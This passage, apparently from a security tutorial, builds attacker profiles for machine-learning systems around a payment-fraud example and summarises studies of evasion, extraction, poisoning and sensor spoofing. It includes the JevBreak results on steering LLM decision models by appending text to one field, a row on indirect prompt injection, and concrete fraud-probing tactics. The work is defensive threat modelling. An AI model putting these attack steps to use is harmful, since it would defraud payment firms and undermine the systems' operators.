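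In the other version of the attack, a mirror hid a traffic cone from a stationary car's sensor at every angle tested. If the car were moving, the attacker would have to infer success from the car's lack of reaction, which is harder to interpret than a sudden stop.

### The myopic attacker

Some attackers can do damage without useful feedback. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) describes one on 5G mobile networks, where operators were expected to use machine learning to divide up bandwidth and power. The attacker is an ordinary subscriber who controls one or more devices and has not broken into the network. The paper calls this attacker "myopic" because it can see only its own devices.

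In their notation, the model M computes a prediction M(F_x) from the features F_x of some data x. The attacker knows some of the features and can change some of those. A network function N then combines the prediction with other input I, such as the behaviour of other users, to produce the result N(M + I). The attacker can't see M(F_x), I or N(M + I). Its own connection may get better or worse, but too many other things affect the connection for the attacker to infer the model's prediction from the change.

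The myopic attacker can't query the model, so it can't adjust its inputs according to the answers. What Apruzzese and colleagues call a "no-box" attacker sees no predictions either, but it knows the features and the training data and can build a good surrogate. The myopic attacker doesn't know enough to do that, so it has to guess.

They tested it on six functions that researchers had proposed for 5G:

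| Function | What the attacker did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separating active from background traffic | Added junk bytes to packets from 6 devices, about 5% of the hosts | After training: strong on 3 of its devices, slight on the other 3. During training: harm to the whole network once altered records replaced at least half of its own |
| Predicting channel quality | Misreported signal strength, or sent extra packets or bytes | False signal strength clearly lowered accuracy from its starting 95%; extra packets alone or bytes alone did nothing |
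| Predicting channel quality with online learning | Sent one false report a minute for 10 minutes | Reports of zero raised the accumulated error much more than reports within 3 points of the truth |
| Recognising how a radio signal is encoded | Disturbed 25, 50 or 100 of 256 measurements | Strong random disturbance defeated both models tested |
| Allocating power among 20 devices | Gave a false position for one device | Its own transmission efficiency rose about 3%; that of others in its cell fell by 3% to 20% |
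| Assigning traffic from the network's own indicators | Changed the day and hour | None |

The online case shows how a few false values can spread. The model made a prediction every second from the last 30 reports, so each false report was used in 30 predictions. Ten false reports affected about 300 of the 600 predictions made in 10 minutes, and the model also updated itself on the false values.

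In the power test, the model computed the right allocation for the positions it received, but one of those positions was false. An operator who monitored only the model's accuracy on its inputs would have found nothing wrong.

Earlier researchers had attacked the same power model with attackers that could see more and controlled all 20 devices. They lowered efficiency by up to 60% with white-box access and up to 20% with black-box access. The myopic attacker, using one device, caused its worst-hit neighbour a loss of about 20%. This isn't directly comparable with the black-box result, because the earlier attacks moved devices by only centimetres, whereas the myopic attacker could claim to be much farther away.

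On the signal-encoding task, an earlier white-box attack with no limits on its changes did severe damage. A more constrained black-box attack did much less, though it was more effective when the attacker could listen to the victim's radio channel. Overall, Apruzzese and colleagues judge that myopic attacks are less disruptive than white- and black-box attacks but take fewer resources to carry out.

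Guessing works here largely because almost any error serves the attacker's goal. The operator pays penalties when service falls below the promised quality, and the attacker doesn't need to find out which of its devices caused the harm. A lack of feedback would be a much bigger problem for someone who wants a particular fraudulent payment approved.

The researchers also tried changes of different strengths and looked at the results, while a real attacker would have to choose one strength without knowing how well it worked. The strongest change isn't always the best choice. When the researchers increased packets and bytes together in the channel-quality test, smaller increases did more damage than larger ones.

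In the attack that failed, the attacker could infer all eight of the model's features but could change only the day and the hour, and no combination of the two altered a prediction. An insider who could also change the network's delay settings did lower the model's accuracy. The first attacker failed because it could change too little, so hiding the list of features would have added no protection.

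All six tests used prototypes built from published designs and public data, because no 5G equipment with machine learning was available for such research at the time. Several operators told the researchers that the attacks were feasible, but the size of the effects on a live network could be quite different. An empty observation entry in a profile is not enough reason to dismiss an attacker.

### Watching several rounds of training

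Other attackers can watch a model during training. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending gradients instead of their data. Each participant's gradients indicate how the model's parameters should change to fit that participant's data. If the payment company trained its fraud model jointly with other firms, the server collecting the gradients could belong to an attacker.

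Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, study an attacker who reads gradients but doesn't interfere. It wants to infer a sensitive fact a about the records behind a gradient, such as the gender that they share. It has the model's parameters for each round it observes, plus a sample of similar data. For every observed round, it computes gradients on its own data and trains a separate model to predict a from them. It then combines the predictions:

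log P(a | G) ≈ Σ_{i∈R} log P(a | g_i) − (|R| − 1) · log P(a) + C

R is the set of rounds the attacker observes, g_i is the gradient from round i, and G is the collection of all these gradients. The sum adds up the evidence, and the second term keeps the attacker's initial belief about a from being counted once for every round. C is the same for every value of a. The formula assumes that the gradients are independent once a is fixed, which is only approximately true.

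On most of the five datasets, combining rounds worked better than using any single round. Li and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. When the attacker had 1,000 samples of its own and used several rounds to infer a hidden attribute, it reached 0.9991 on census records and 0.8122 on medical records.

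Watching more rounds didn't always help the attacker. With only 100 samples, an attacker who watched 10 rounds did no better than one who watched 5. Li and colleagues think this is because gradients become small and hard to tell apart late in training, so an attacker with little data then estimates each round poorly, and the errors add up when the estimates are summed. Attacks on single rounds also became weaker as training went on. The profile should therefore record which rounds the attacker can watch as well as how many.

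### How much can 2,000 answers reveal?

The payment company might wonder how much more the fraud attacker would learn if the company displayed the model's score as well as the decision. It can roughly compare the two options by counting bits, since an answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information.

An approve-or-decline answer has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, and 2,000 answers a week carry at most 2,000 bits. A score from 0.000 to 1.000 has 1,001 possible values and carries at most 9.97 bits, so 2,000 scores could carry about 20,000 bits, ten times as much. If the attacker can also tell whether each decision arrived quickly or slowly, response time could add up to another 2,000 bits.

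The attacker will almost certainly get less than this. To begin with, an answer carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the company approves a share p of the attacker's payments, the average information in an answer is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

With 95% approved, H is about 0.29 bits, and the week's 2,000 answers carry at most about 570 bits. The attacker could get closer to 2,000 bits by choosing payments that the model is about equally likely to approve or decline, but it would first have to find them, and 1,000 declined payments a week might attract attention. Scores also carry less information if most of them fall between 0.010 and 0.030, because the attacker can largely predict them.

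Answers also overlap. Submitting an identical payment to an unchanged model reveals nothing new, and a nearly identical one reveals little.

Much of the information an attacker sees may be about things the attacker doesn't care about. Li and colleagues measure the part that matters with mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much an observation Y reduces uncertainty about a secret X. Sending fewer bits doesn't necessarily reduce it. In one of their tests, a defence that discarded 99% of the values in each gradient stopped an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the defence still scored 0.78, compared with 0.94 when there was no defence, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right.

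So hiding the scores would cut the maximum number of bits by 90% but might not make attacks 90% less successful. In the experiments by Suri and colleagues, hiding them lowered the attacker's accuracy only slightly.

The bounds are still useful for ruling things out. Li and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for any attacker, however clever. With information measured in bits, it is

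P(error) ≥ ( H(X) − I(X; Y) − 1 ) / log₂( |X| − 1 ),

where H(X) is the attacker's initial uncertainty and |X| is the number of possible secrets. For example, suppose that it takes 10,000 bits to specify the fraud model exactly and that every possibility is equally likely. After a week of approve-or-decline answers, the attacker's best guess at the exact model would be wrong at least (10,000 − 2,000 − 1) / 10,000 ≈ 80% of the time. With 20,000 bits of scores, the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out.

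An attacker rarely needs the exact model, though. A rough copy that agrees with most of the company's decisions could take far fewer bits. The attacker can't simply combine answers from several weeks, because the company retrains the model every week. Five weeks of answers could carry 10,000 bits, but they would describe five different models.

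## Step three: bound what the attacker can change

To get 2,000 answers a week, the fraud attacker has to submit 2,000 payments, and what it can achieve with them depends on what it can put in them. The modeller can set out this part of the profile, the domain of influence, by answering four questions:

- Which data can the attacker create, change or delete?
- By how much?
- How often?
- What else changes as a result?

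The last question matters because fields are often connected. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from network flows, records that each summarise one exchange between two machines. A flow's average time between packets is its duration divided by its number of packets. If an attacker stretches a flow of 100 packets from 10 seconds to 20, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The attacker can bring it back to 0.1 by sending 100 more packets, but this doubles the packet count and probably increases the number of bytes too.

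### Changing the numbers and changing the object

A model takes a list of features as input, but the attacker usually handles the thing those features describe, such as a payment or a program. Researchers call a change to the list a feature-space attack and a change to the thing itself a problem-space attack.

A feature-space attack looks for a small change δ to the feature list x that makes the model h_θ give something other than the right answer y. In slightly different notation, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, write this as

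minimise ‖δ‖ subject to h_θ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ B_φ(x) ∩ T.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, B_φ(x) contains every list within distance φ of x, and T contains every list that obeys the rules of the domain. For example, network traffic can carry TCP flags only if it uses TCP, one of the internet's main protocols. Many published attacks leave out T.

For a problem-space attack, let z be the real object and g the program that turns it into features, so that x = g(z). The attacker chooses an action t from A, the set of actions it can actually carry out, and needs

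h_θ(g(t(z))) ≠ y, where t ∈ A and t(z) still serves the attacker's goal.

This attacker can change x only by changing z, so it can reach only the lists in R(z) = { g(t(z)) : t ∈ A }. A feature-space test overstates the attack whenever it succeeds with a list outside R(z). The test can also understate the attack, because the researcher picks φ, and a small φ might rule out a change that any customer can make, such as raising a payment from $20 to $2,000.

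*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) compares changing a feature with changing the traffic itself, using an attacker who wants a flow to last longer. In feature space, the attacker just raises the number that records the flow's duration. In practice, it has to rewrite its malware to add delays between packets. To edit the number directly, it would have to take over the part of the detector that converts traffic into features.

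The fraud attacker faces the same problem with the average size of recent payments. Suppose this field covers an account's last 20 payments, all for $20, and the attacker wants to raise it to $200 so that a large fraudulent payment looks ordinary. This takes one edit in feature space, but with real payments the attacker could need to make 12 payments of $320, since (12 × 320 + 8 × 20) / 20 = 200. Those payments cost $3,840, although the attacker may get most of it back if it controls the merchant. They also use up 12 of the account's 20 payments for the week, and the early ones may themselves look suspicious.

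### Attacks that have to obey the rules

Several groups have tested how much these limits weaken attacks on network intrusion detectors, and their results conflict. Alhussien and colleagues used four kinds of constraint. In the formulas, f is a field's original value, f̂ is its value after the attack, η is the change, k is another field and R is a relationship between two fields.

| Constraint | Formula | Example |
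|---|---|---|
| Mutability | f̂ = f for fixed fields; f̂ = f + η for the rest | Protocol, service and connection state stay fixed |
| Value | min(f) ≤ f̂ ≤ max(f) for numbers; exactly one category for category fields | A packet's "time to live" can't exceed 255 |
| Dependency | R(f̂, k̂) = R(f, k) | The average time between packets still equals duration divided by packets |
| Distribution | Mean and standard deviation of f̂ stay close to those of f | If most packets are small, the altered ones are small too |

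The first three constraints cover which data changes, how much it changes and what else changes. None of the four limits how often the attacker can act. The distribution constraint also differs from the others because an attacker can break it, at a higher risk of standing out.

These constraints greatly weakened the white-box attacks. On one set of traffic records, an attack called C&W fooled a neural network 99.30% of the time without constraints and 42.20% of the time with them. The success rate of another, DeepFool, fell from 95.15% to 34.36% on a second set of records, and fell to almost zero on the first. The success rate of a black-box attack called ZOO hardly changed, but its best rate without constraints was only about 28%, and its main target was a decision tree instead of the neural network.

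The 42.20% could be too high, since about a quarter of the C&W examples were still invalid traffic after the researchers applied the constraints. It could also be too low, because the procedure altered each flow first and then forced the result to fit the constraints, which may have undone some of the changes that fooled the model. An attacker who accounted for the constraints from the start might keep more of those changes.

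The 2021 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues supports this suspicion. They had an algorithm learn the rules from data, using 11 features for network traffic and 10 for phishing websites. Up to 82% of the examples made by projected gradient descent broke the rules. They then used a solver to try to repair each example by changing up to 20% of its features, and counted any it couldn't repair as failed attacks. On the phishing data, this raised the model's accuracy by as much as 34%. They deliberately used the loosest rules their method could learn, so real constraints might protect a model better.

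But they also built an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The rules mainly hampered projected gradient descent, which changed many features at once.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, found that constraints gave little protection. Its attack obeyed the constraints while it searched. If it switched a flow to a service that runs only over TCP, it also switched the protocol to TCP and cleared the fields that no longer applied. The white-box attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and in one run it changed only about four features per flow.

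This result may differ from the 42.20% partly because the attacker can change different data in the two studies. The 2020 attack often changed a flow's service to IRC, a chat system, because most IRC traffic in the training data was harmless. Alhussien and colleagues treat the service as fixed, so their attacker couldn't have done this.

It isn't clear that a real attack would still work after such a switch, and Sheatsley and colleagues had no practical way to check. Instead, they stopped the attacker from changing random sets of features, reasoning that some features must stay the same for the attack to work. The success rate began to fall when the attacker was down to about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still slightly under 50% with five. These attackers had white-box knowledge and edited feature lists, and the researchers started from the clearest examples of each attack, so the rate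 against a real detector could be much lower. Even so, a company can't assume it is safe just because an attacker controls only a few features.

### Realistic powers over a network detector

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker that already controls at least one device inside a network and wants to stay hidden from a machine-learning detector. They list five "powers" that the attacker might have over the detector and judge how realistic each one is. The middle column below shows where each power fits in the three-part model.

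| Power | Part of the profile | Realistic level |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knowledge if the attacker can read it, influence if it can write to it | Usually none |
| Feature set | Knowledge | Partial, because experts can guess some features |
| Detection model | Knowledge | None |
| Oracle, meaning feedback on the attacker's inputs | Observation | None, or a few uncertain answers |
| Manipulation depth | Influence | Changes to real traffic only |

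The attacker rarely gets feedback, because a detector sends its alerts to the network's administrators. The attacker might learn something if the detector automatically blocks suspicious traffic, or if the attacker can buy the same product and experiment on its own copy. On the real network, a careful attacker spreads its tests over days or weeks to avoid alerts.

The most realistic attacker, then, changes real traffic, knows some of the features and gets no feedback, much like the myopic attacker on a 5G network. Few published attacks looked like this. Only five of the 38 attack scenarios listed by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose survey runs to March 2021, involve changes to real traffic. In one of the five, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in 2019, an attacker who knew only some of the features and had no access to the detector lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

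These ratings come from argument and a reading of the literature, not from measurements of real attackers. They also depend on the type of system. A payment company has to tell customers whether their payments went through, so the fraud attacker gets regular feedback that a network intruder would not.

### One field of a record

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an attacker can do with a single field on seven "decision models", which read a record and choose one answer from a fixed list. For example, a model might read a customer's complaint and choose the team that should handle it. The attacker can add text to the end of one field, such as the complaint, but can't change the original text, the other fields, the question or the list of answers. After each attempt, the attacker sees the model's answer and the probability of every option.

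The researchers took 240 records from 16 tasks and tried to make each model give every wrong answer to each record. This produced 990 pairs of record and target answer per model. The success rates include only records that the model answered correctly before the attack.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Chosen wrong answer obtained | Records where every wrong answer was obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
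| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Depending on the model, a successful attack took a median of 17 to 72 queries and cost between $0.0020 and $0.0201. Only a very strict limit on queries would therefore stop it. The method allowed 256 queries per combination, though the paper reports the highest number used as 251 in one place and 261 in another.

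A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists this attacker. Clef and gpt-6-luna were almost equally accurate, but the attacker obtained its chosen answer 19 percentage points more often on gpt-6-luna. The task also mattered a lot. On three tasks where the record's content determines the answer, such as identifying the type of a legal clause, the attack on the JEV models succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time. When models had to work out from a bug report which file a fix had changed, the attack succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on every model. The added text could name a plausible file without contradicting anything in the report.

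Some companies accept a model's confident answers automatically and send the rest to human reviewers, so an attack can also affect the reviewers' work. With the cut-off at a probability of 0.85, the attacker could get a wrong answer accepted without review in at most 4.9% of confident decisions on four of the models, about one in five on two others, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5. Many failed attacks still lowered the model's confidence, pushing 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the cut-off, so an attacker who couldn't get its chosen answer could still overload the reviewers.

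Birur and colleagues work for a security vendor, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. Reported success rates for earlier attacks on decision models range from 1.8% to 73%, with different tasks and methods, so the exact figures probably depend a lot on the set-up. The added text also states the answer the attacker wants, and a person who read the record might well notice it. The attacker in the experiment saw probabilities, and the researchers didn't test one who sees only the final answer, as the fraud attacker does.

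### A check between two sensors

A company might try to catch a false input by comparing it with data the attacker can't change. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on software that combines data from a car's camera and LiDAR. Their attacker can use a laser to add up to 200 false points to the LiDAR's 3D map, but can't interfere with the camera. It knows roughly where nearby vehicles are and nothing about the software.

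When the attacker ignored the camera and put false LiDAR points in an empty stretch of road, some of the systems that combine the two sensors resisted more than 99% of attacks. The software could discard the false object because it appeared in the LiDAR data but not in the camera image.

The researchers then put the points in line with a vehicle that the camera could see. A single camera image shows a vehicle's direction but doesn't determine its distance. The positions that match the vehicle's outline in the image fill a frustum, a pyramid with its top cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. False points anywhere in the frustum are consistent with the image, even if they put the vehicle at the wrong distance.

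All eight systems in the study were vulnerable to this attack, including the five that used both sensors. It could make the software report a vehicle that wasn't there, miss a real one or put one in the wrong place. The attacker didn't need great precision, because a random cluster of points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car. The evaluation used recorded driving data and a simulator to cover more than 75 million scenarios, but the researchers also showed with existing hardware that the attack is physically possible.

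The camera limits this attacker's choice of direction but not its choice of distance. A modeller should therefore write down exactly what a check compares, and remove from the domain of influence only the changes that the comparison would catch. If the payment company compared each payment with the account's average, the attacker could set the payment directly and move the average with its 12 payments of $320. The check would slow the attacker down and cost it money, but wouldn't stop it.

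### The influence entry for the fraud attacker

The payment company can now fill in this part of the profile for the attacker with 100 accounts.

| Fields | By how much | How often | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 set directly, such as the amount and the delivery address | Any value the form accepts, provided that the payment still serves the goal | On each of 2,000 payments a week | The account's payment history and the next set of training data |
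| 3 moved indirectly, such as the average size of recent payments | As far as the account's own payments can shift them | Gradually, with 20 payments a week per account | Other history fields; the attacker also uses up money and payments |
| 11 out of reach, such as the date the account opened | Not at all | Never | Nothing |

The list would be too short if it included only the 6 fields on the payment form and left out the 3 that the company's own software calculates from past payments. The company could also misjudge the 11 fixed fields. The attacker can't change the date an account opened, but it can use its oldest account for the payment that matters most. The company should also consider all 100 accounts together. If one of the 11 fields counted recent payments to a merchant from all customers, one account might barely change it, but 100 accounts could change it a lot, so the field would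 belong with the indirect ones.

The list would be too long if the company included all 20 of the model's input fields because a feature-space test had changed them all. Changes that only an insider could make don't belong on the list either. Treating the fields as independent also overstates what the attacker can do, since it allows impossible records, such as an account with an average payment of $200 but no payment above $20. Leaving out rates and costs makes the attacker look stronger than it is. For example, raising the average to $200 on all 100 accounts would take 1,200 of the week's 2,000 payments and move $384,000.

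If the company isn't sure whether an attacker can change a field, it can make payments from a few test accounts and record which of the 20 fields change.

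## Step four: match attacks to the attacker profile

Once the profile is complete, the modeller can check which attacks it allows. Write the profile as three sets, (K, O, I), for what the attacker knows, what it can observe and what it can influence. Write the minimum needs of an attack a in the same way, as (K_a, O_a, I_a). The attack is feasible only if

K_a ⊆ K, O_a ⊆ O and I_a ⊆ I,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. An attacker who lacks one necessary item can't carry out the attack, however much else it has.

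This notation isn't standard. The closest published method is probably the one in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022). The paper lists the capabilities each attack on a mobile network requires and compares them with the capabilities each possible attacker has.

The rule works only if the modeller fills in the sets carefully. Each set should include whatever follows from its other items, so an O that contains scores should also contain decisions. Some items need amounts, since 2,000 answers a week are enough for an attack that takes 500 but not for one that takes 5,000. An attack that works in two ways needs an entry for each.

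The rule can exclude infeasible attacks, but it doesn't predict whether a feasible one will succeed. In the digit-recognition experiments by Suciu and colleagues, attackers had everything they needed to attack through a surrogate, yet they fooled the target only 3% to 20% of the time.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Knowledge | Observation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Features, architecture and parameters | None | Change an input |
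| Query-based evasion using scores | The task and some of the inputs | Scores for its own inputs | Submit many altered inputs |
| Query-based evasion using decisions | The task and some of the inputs | Decisions on its own inputs | Submit many altered inputs |
| Transfer from a surrogate | A surrogate | None | Change an input |
| Model extraction | The task and some of the inputs | Inputs paired with the model's answers | Submit inputs, unless it can watch other people's |
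| Membership inference | The record in question and, usually, similar data | The model's answer for that record | Submit the record |
| Unguided poisoning | Roughly what the system learns from | None | Add or change training data |
| Guided poisoning | The model's internals or a surrogate | None | Add or change training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | That a language model will read certain content | None | Write to that content |

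"None" means that the attack can work without feedback, although feedback would usually help. Habler and colleagues list query access as a requirement even for white-box evasion, because the attacker has to send the altered input to the model. The three-part model treats sending inputs separately from seeing outputs, so a white-box attacker who never sees the output can still carry out the attack.

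Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, separate evasion attacks that use the model's gradients from those that use its scores or only its decisions. ZOO, a score-based attack, shows why the difference matters. It estimates how the score f depends on input field i with

∂f/∂x_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h,

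where h is a small amount and e_i picks out field i, leaving the others alone. If the payment company displayed scores, the fraud attacker could make two payments for each of the 6 fields it sets directly, and 12 payments would give it one estimate. With only decisions, the company would usually approve both payments in a pair or decline both. The difference would be zero, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

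An attack that uses decisions starts from two inputs that get different answers and searches between them. Suppose the company approves a payment of $20 and declines an otherwise similar one of $2,000. If the attacker sets each new payment halfway between the highest approved amount and the lowest declined one, the gap halves each time, so 10 payments narrow it from $1,980 to less than $2. The attacker can then make small changes around that point to find out which fields change the decision. The attacker spends money on every test payment the company approves.

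Membership inference usually requires data as well as access to the model. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) notes that most such attacks assume the attacker has data similar to the training data, which it uses to build models for comparison. The attacker also needs the record whose membership it is testing.

Poisoning can require little knowledge. According to *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an attacker with access to neither the training data nor the learning algorithm can still inject new data. An attacker who knows the training data can alter it directly, according to the survey. Altering it also requires write access, which needs a separate entry under influence.

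The row for indirect prompt injection is based on the "resource control" capability in the NIST taxonomy. An attacker who wants the language model to reveal a secret also needs some way to see what the model reveals, so the attacker's profile needs another item under observation.

### Why one strength scale fails

One attacker is at least as capable as another if each of its three sets contains the other's matching set. By this test, a customer with 100 accounts is at least as capable as a customer with one, but many pairs of attackers can't be ranked.

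Suppose a data supplier sends the payment company 5,000 labeled payment records a week for training. The supplier chooses all 20 fields and the label in each record, but never sees the model's decisions. The customer sees decisions on its own payments, but can't choose the 11 fixed fields or write labels directly. The customer can therefore carry out query-based evasion, which the supplier can't. The supplier can use its records to make the model treat accounts opened on a certain date as safe. A customer would need far more effort to do this, and might not be able to do it at all.

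No single strength score can correctly describe both the customer and the supplier, because each can do something the other can't. If a higher score means that an attacker can do everything a lower-scoring one can, neither can score higher than the other. Equal scores would also be wrong, because they would suggest equal abilities.

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks an attacker's access to data from weak to strong as read, inject, modify and corrupt. This ranking works if each level includes the ones below it, but the fraud customer can inject payments into the training data without being able to read the rest. Someone with a stolen copy of the data has only read access.

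A company can safely drop an attacker from its list only if another attacker on the list has everything the first one has. It could drop the customer with one account, but it would have to keep both the customer with 100 accounts and the supplier.

### Match again after each gain

A successful attack can give the attacker something that it needs for another. The fraud attacker, for instance, can turn its payments (I) and the decisions on them (O) into a copy of the model (K). The modeller therefore has to repeat the match:

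1. Find every attack whose needs the profile meets.
2. Add whatever the attacker would gain from each of them.
3. Match the larger profile against the whole list again, and stop when a round adds nothing.

The process has to end, because the list of items is finite and each round only adds to the profile.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tests such a sequence on a mobile network. The attacker is a malicious app running beside the target app. It reads the target's inputs and decisions from shared storage, trains several surrogates and keeps the one that agrees best with the target. It uses this surrogate to work out how to alter the target's inputs. The malicious app also needs permission to write to the shared storage, which it might get if the operator sets permissions too loosely.

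*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* observes that a black-box attacker who steals a model could then operate in a white-box setting. This is true if the copy is exact, but most copies are approximate. When Gajjar and colleagues attacked an app that detects radio jamming, the attack's success depended heavily on the quality of the surrogate. With the same method and limit on the changes, the app's accuracy fell to 22.0% with one surrogate design and only to 97.2% with another. After an extraction attack, the modeller should therefore add "a surrogate" to K, and add "the parameters" only if the attacker could recover them exactly.

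The choice of attack also depends on how much time the attacker has. Some apps on this network make a decision every 10 milliseconds to one second, too fast for the attacker to calculate a separate change for each input. Gajjar and colleagues therefore also tested a single change, calculated in advance and applied to every input. With their most effective surrogate and changes of about the same average size, separate changes reduced the app's accuracy to 22.0%, while the single change reduced it to 60.3%. An attacker that can alter every input may still lack the time to use the strongest attack, so its influence entry should record how quickly it has to act.

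Repeating the match gives an upper limit on what the attacker can do, because it never removes anything from the attacker's profile. In practice, payments that the fraud attacker uses to copy the model aren't available for later attacks, and the copy becomes less accurate when the company retrains its model. The modeller has to check that the whole sequence of attacks fits within the attacker's query budget and time.

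### The fraud customer and a dishonest analyst

We can compare the customer who has 100 accounts with an analyst inside the payment company. The analyst knows all 20 fields and the type of algorithm, and can read the training data and the model's scores on past payments, but not its parameters. The analyst can also correct up to 50 labels a week. For now, we assume the analyst can't submit payments.

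| Attack | Customer with 100 accounts | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | No, lacks the parameters | No, lacks the parameters and can't submit payments |
| Query-based evasion using scores | No, sees only decisions | No, can't submit payments |
| Query-based evasion using decisions | Yes | No, can't submit payments |
| Model extraction | Yes, and gains a surrogate | Yes, from past payments, and gains a better surrogate |
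| Transfer from a surrogate | In round two | No, can't submit payments |
| Membership inference | No, lacks other people's records and can't submit them | Unnecessary, can read the training data |
| Unguided poisoning | Yes, through its own payments | Yes, through the labels |
| Guided poisoning | In round two | In round two |
| Indirect prompt injection | No, the system has no language model | No, the system has no language model |

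In round one, the customer builds a surrogate model from the decisions on its payments. In round two, it can use the surrogate to prepare fraudulent payments or to choose payments that would do the most damage as training data. A third round adds nothing. If the customer uses 1,500 payments to build the surrogate, it has 500 left that week for everything else.

The analyst can extract the model without submitting anything, because the company's records already contain inputs and scores for up to 1,000,000 payments a week. The analyst's surrogate should be much better than the customer's, but the analyst can't use it for evasion without a way to make payments. The surrogate can still help the analyst choose which 50 labels to change.

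The assumption that the analyst can't submit payments may fail, because the analyst could give the surrogate to a friend with one account. The friend could hardly learn the model from 20 decisions a week, but could use the surrogate to prepare 20 payments. The company should therefore also match attacks to the combined profile of people who might work together, since they could carry out attacks that none of them could alone.

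The same table can help the company decide what to take away from an attacker. Query-based evasion and model extraction both require the customer to make many payments and see the decisions. Poisoning requires many payments that the company then trains on. The company could block all three attacks by strictly limiting the number of payments. Hiding its decisions and leaving the customer's payments out of training would also work, but the company can't hide its decisions from customers. It would therefore have to limit payments, which means recognising that one person controls the 100 accounts.

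*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) studies a similar problem in security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange protected messages. It looks for the smallest sets of assumptions that stop every attack. In one protocol, a reply is encrypted with two keys, and an attacker needs both to forge it. Keeping either key secret stops the forgery, so there are two smallest sets, neither weaker than the other. Attacks in the paper either work under given assumptions or don't, whereas in machine learning a limit on payments may only make an attack less successful, so the company would need to test how low the limit has to be.

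### Matching attackers and attacks on a mobile network

Habler and colleagues carry out this kind of matching for O-RAN, an open design for the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. O-RAN lets an operator combine equipment and software from different suppliers, so outsiders may control some of the components. Machine-learning apps help to manage the network, for example by choosing which cell should serve each phone, a task called traffic steering. (A cell is the area that one set of antennas covers.)

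They divide an attacker's capabilities into access and knowledge, and describe them as partly ordered. Access to the model can mean seeing scores or only decisions. Access to data ranges from the processed training set to the signals an attacker's own phone sends. Knowledge of the model ranges from its exact settings to its general task, and knowledge of the data ranges from the actual training records to their statistical properties. "Access" again includes both reading and writing, so a modeller would have to split some of these items between observation and influence.

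The analysis names six kinds of attacker, including dishonest or compromised suppliers. Here is what it gives to four of the possible positions:

| Attacker's position | Data knowledge | Model knowledge | Data access | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the data-collection software | Raw data | None listed | Raw data | None listed |
| Developer of the software that runs the model | Features | Exact settings | Features | Scores |
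| Hardware provider | Training data | Exact settings | Training data | Scores |
| Phone | Raw data | Task | Its own signals | Decisions |

The data-collection developer and the phone can't be ranked as attackers. The developer can reach raw data from the whole network but gets no outputs from the model, while the phone gets outputs but controls only its own signals.

A large matrix then matches the attackers to techniques from 13 families of attack. The matches depend heavily on the capabilities listed for each attacker. For a company that supplies data or models, the summary table lists the same capabilities as for a phone, but the text describes full knowledge and control of the training data, the training process and the model. The supplier could carry out a white-box attack with the capabilities in the text, but not with those in the table.

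Habler and colleagues also demonstrate an attack on traffic steering. The attacker controls a phone, can alter its signals, knows the model's task and sees which cell serves the phone. The goal is to keep good service while making the model classify the phone's signal as poor. Such errors could flood the operator with alerts and cause unnecessary switches between cells. They used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's decisions, on a model that sorts signals into four quality levels. They show one altered signal that the model classified as poor although the experts' rules rated it excellent, but they report no success rate.

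The paper's demonstration was easier than the attack it describes. It ran on a fixed set of simulated data and started from two signals in the training set, though a real phone could perhaps record suitable signals itself. A real phone would also detect only whether its cell changed, not the model's quality rating, and the cell change depends on other steps as well.

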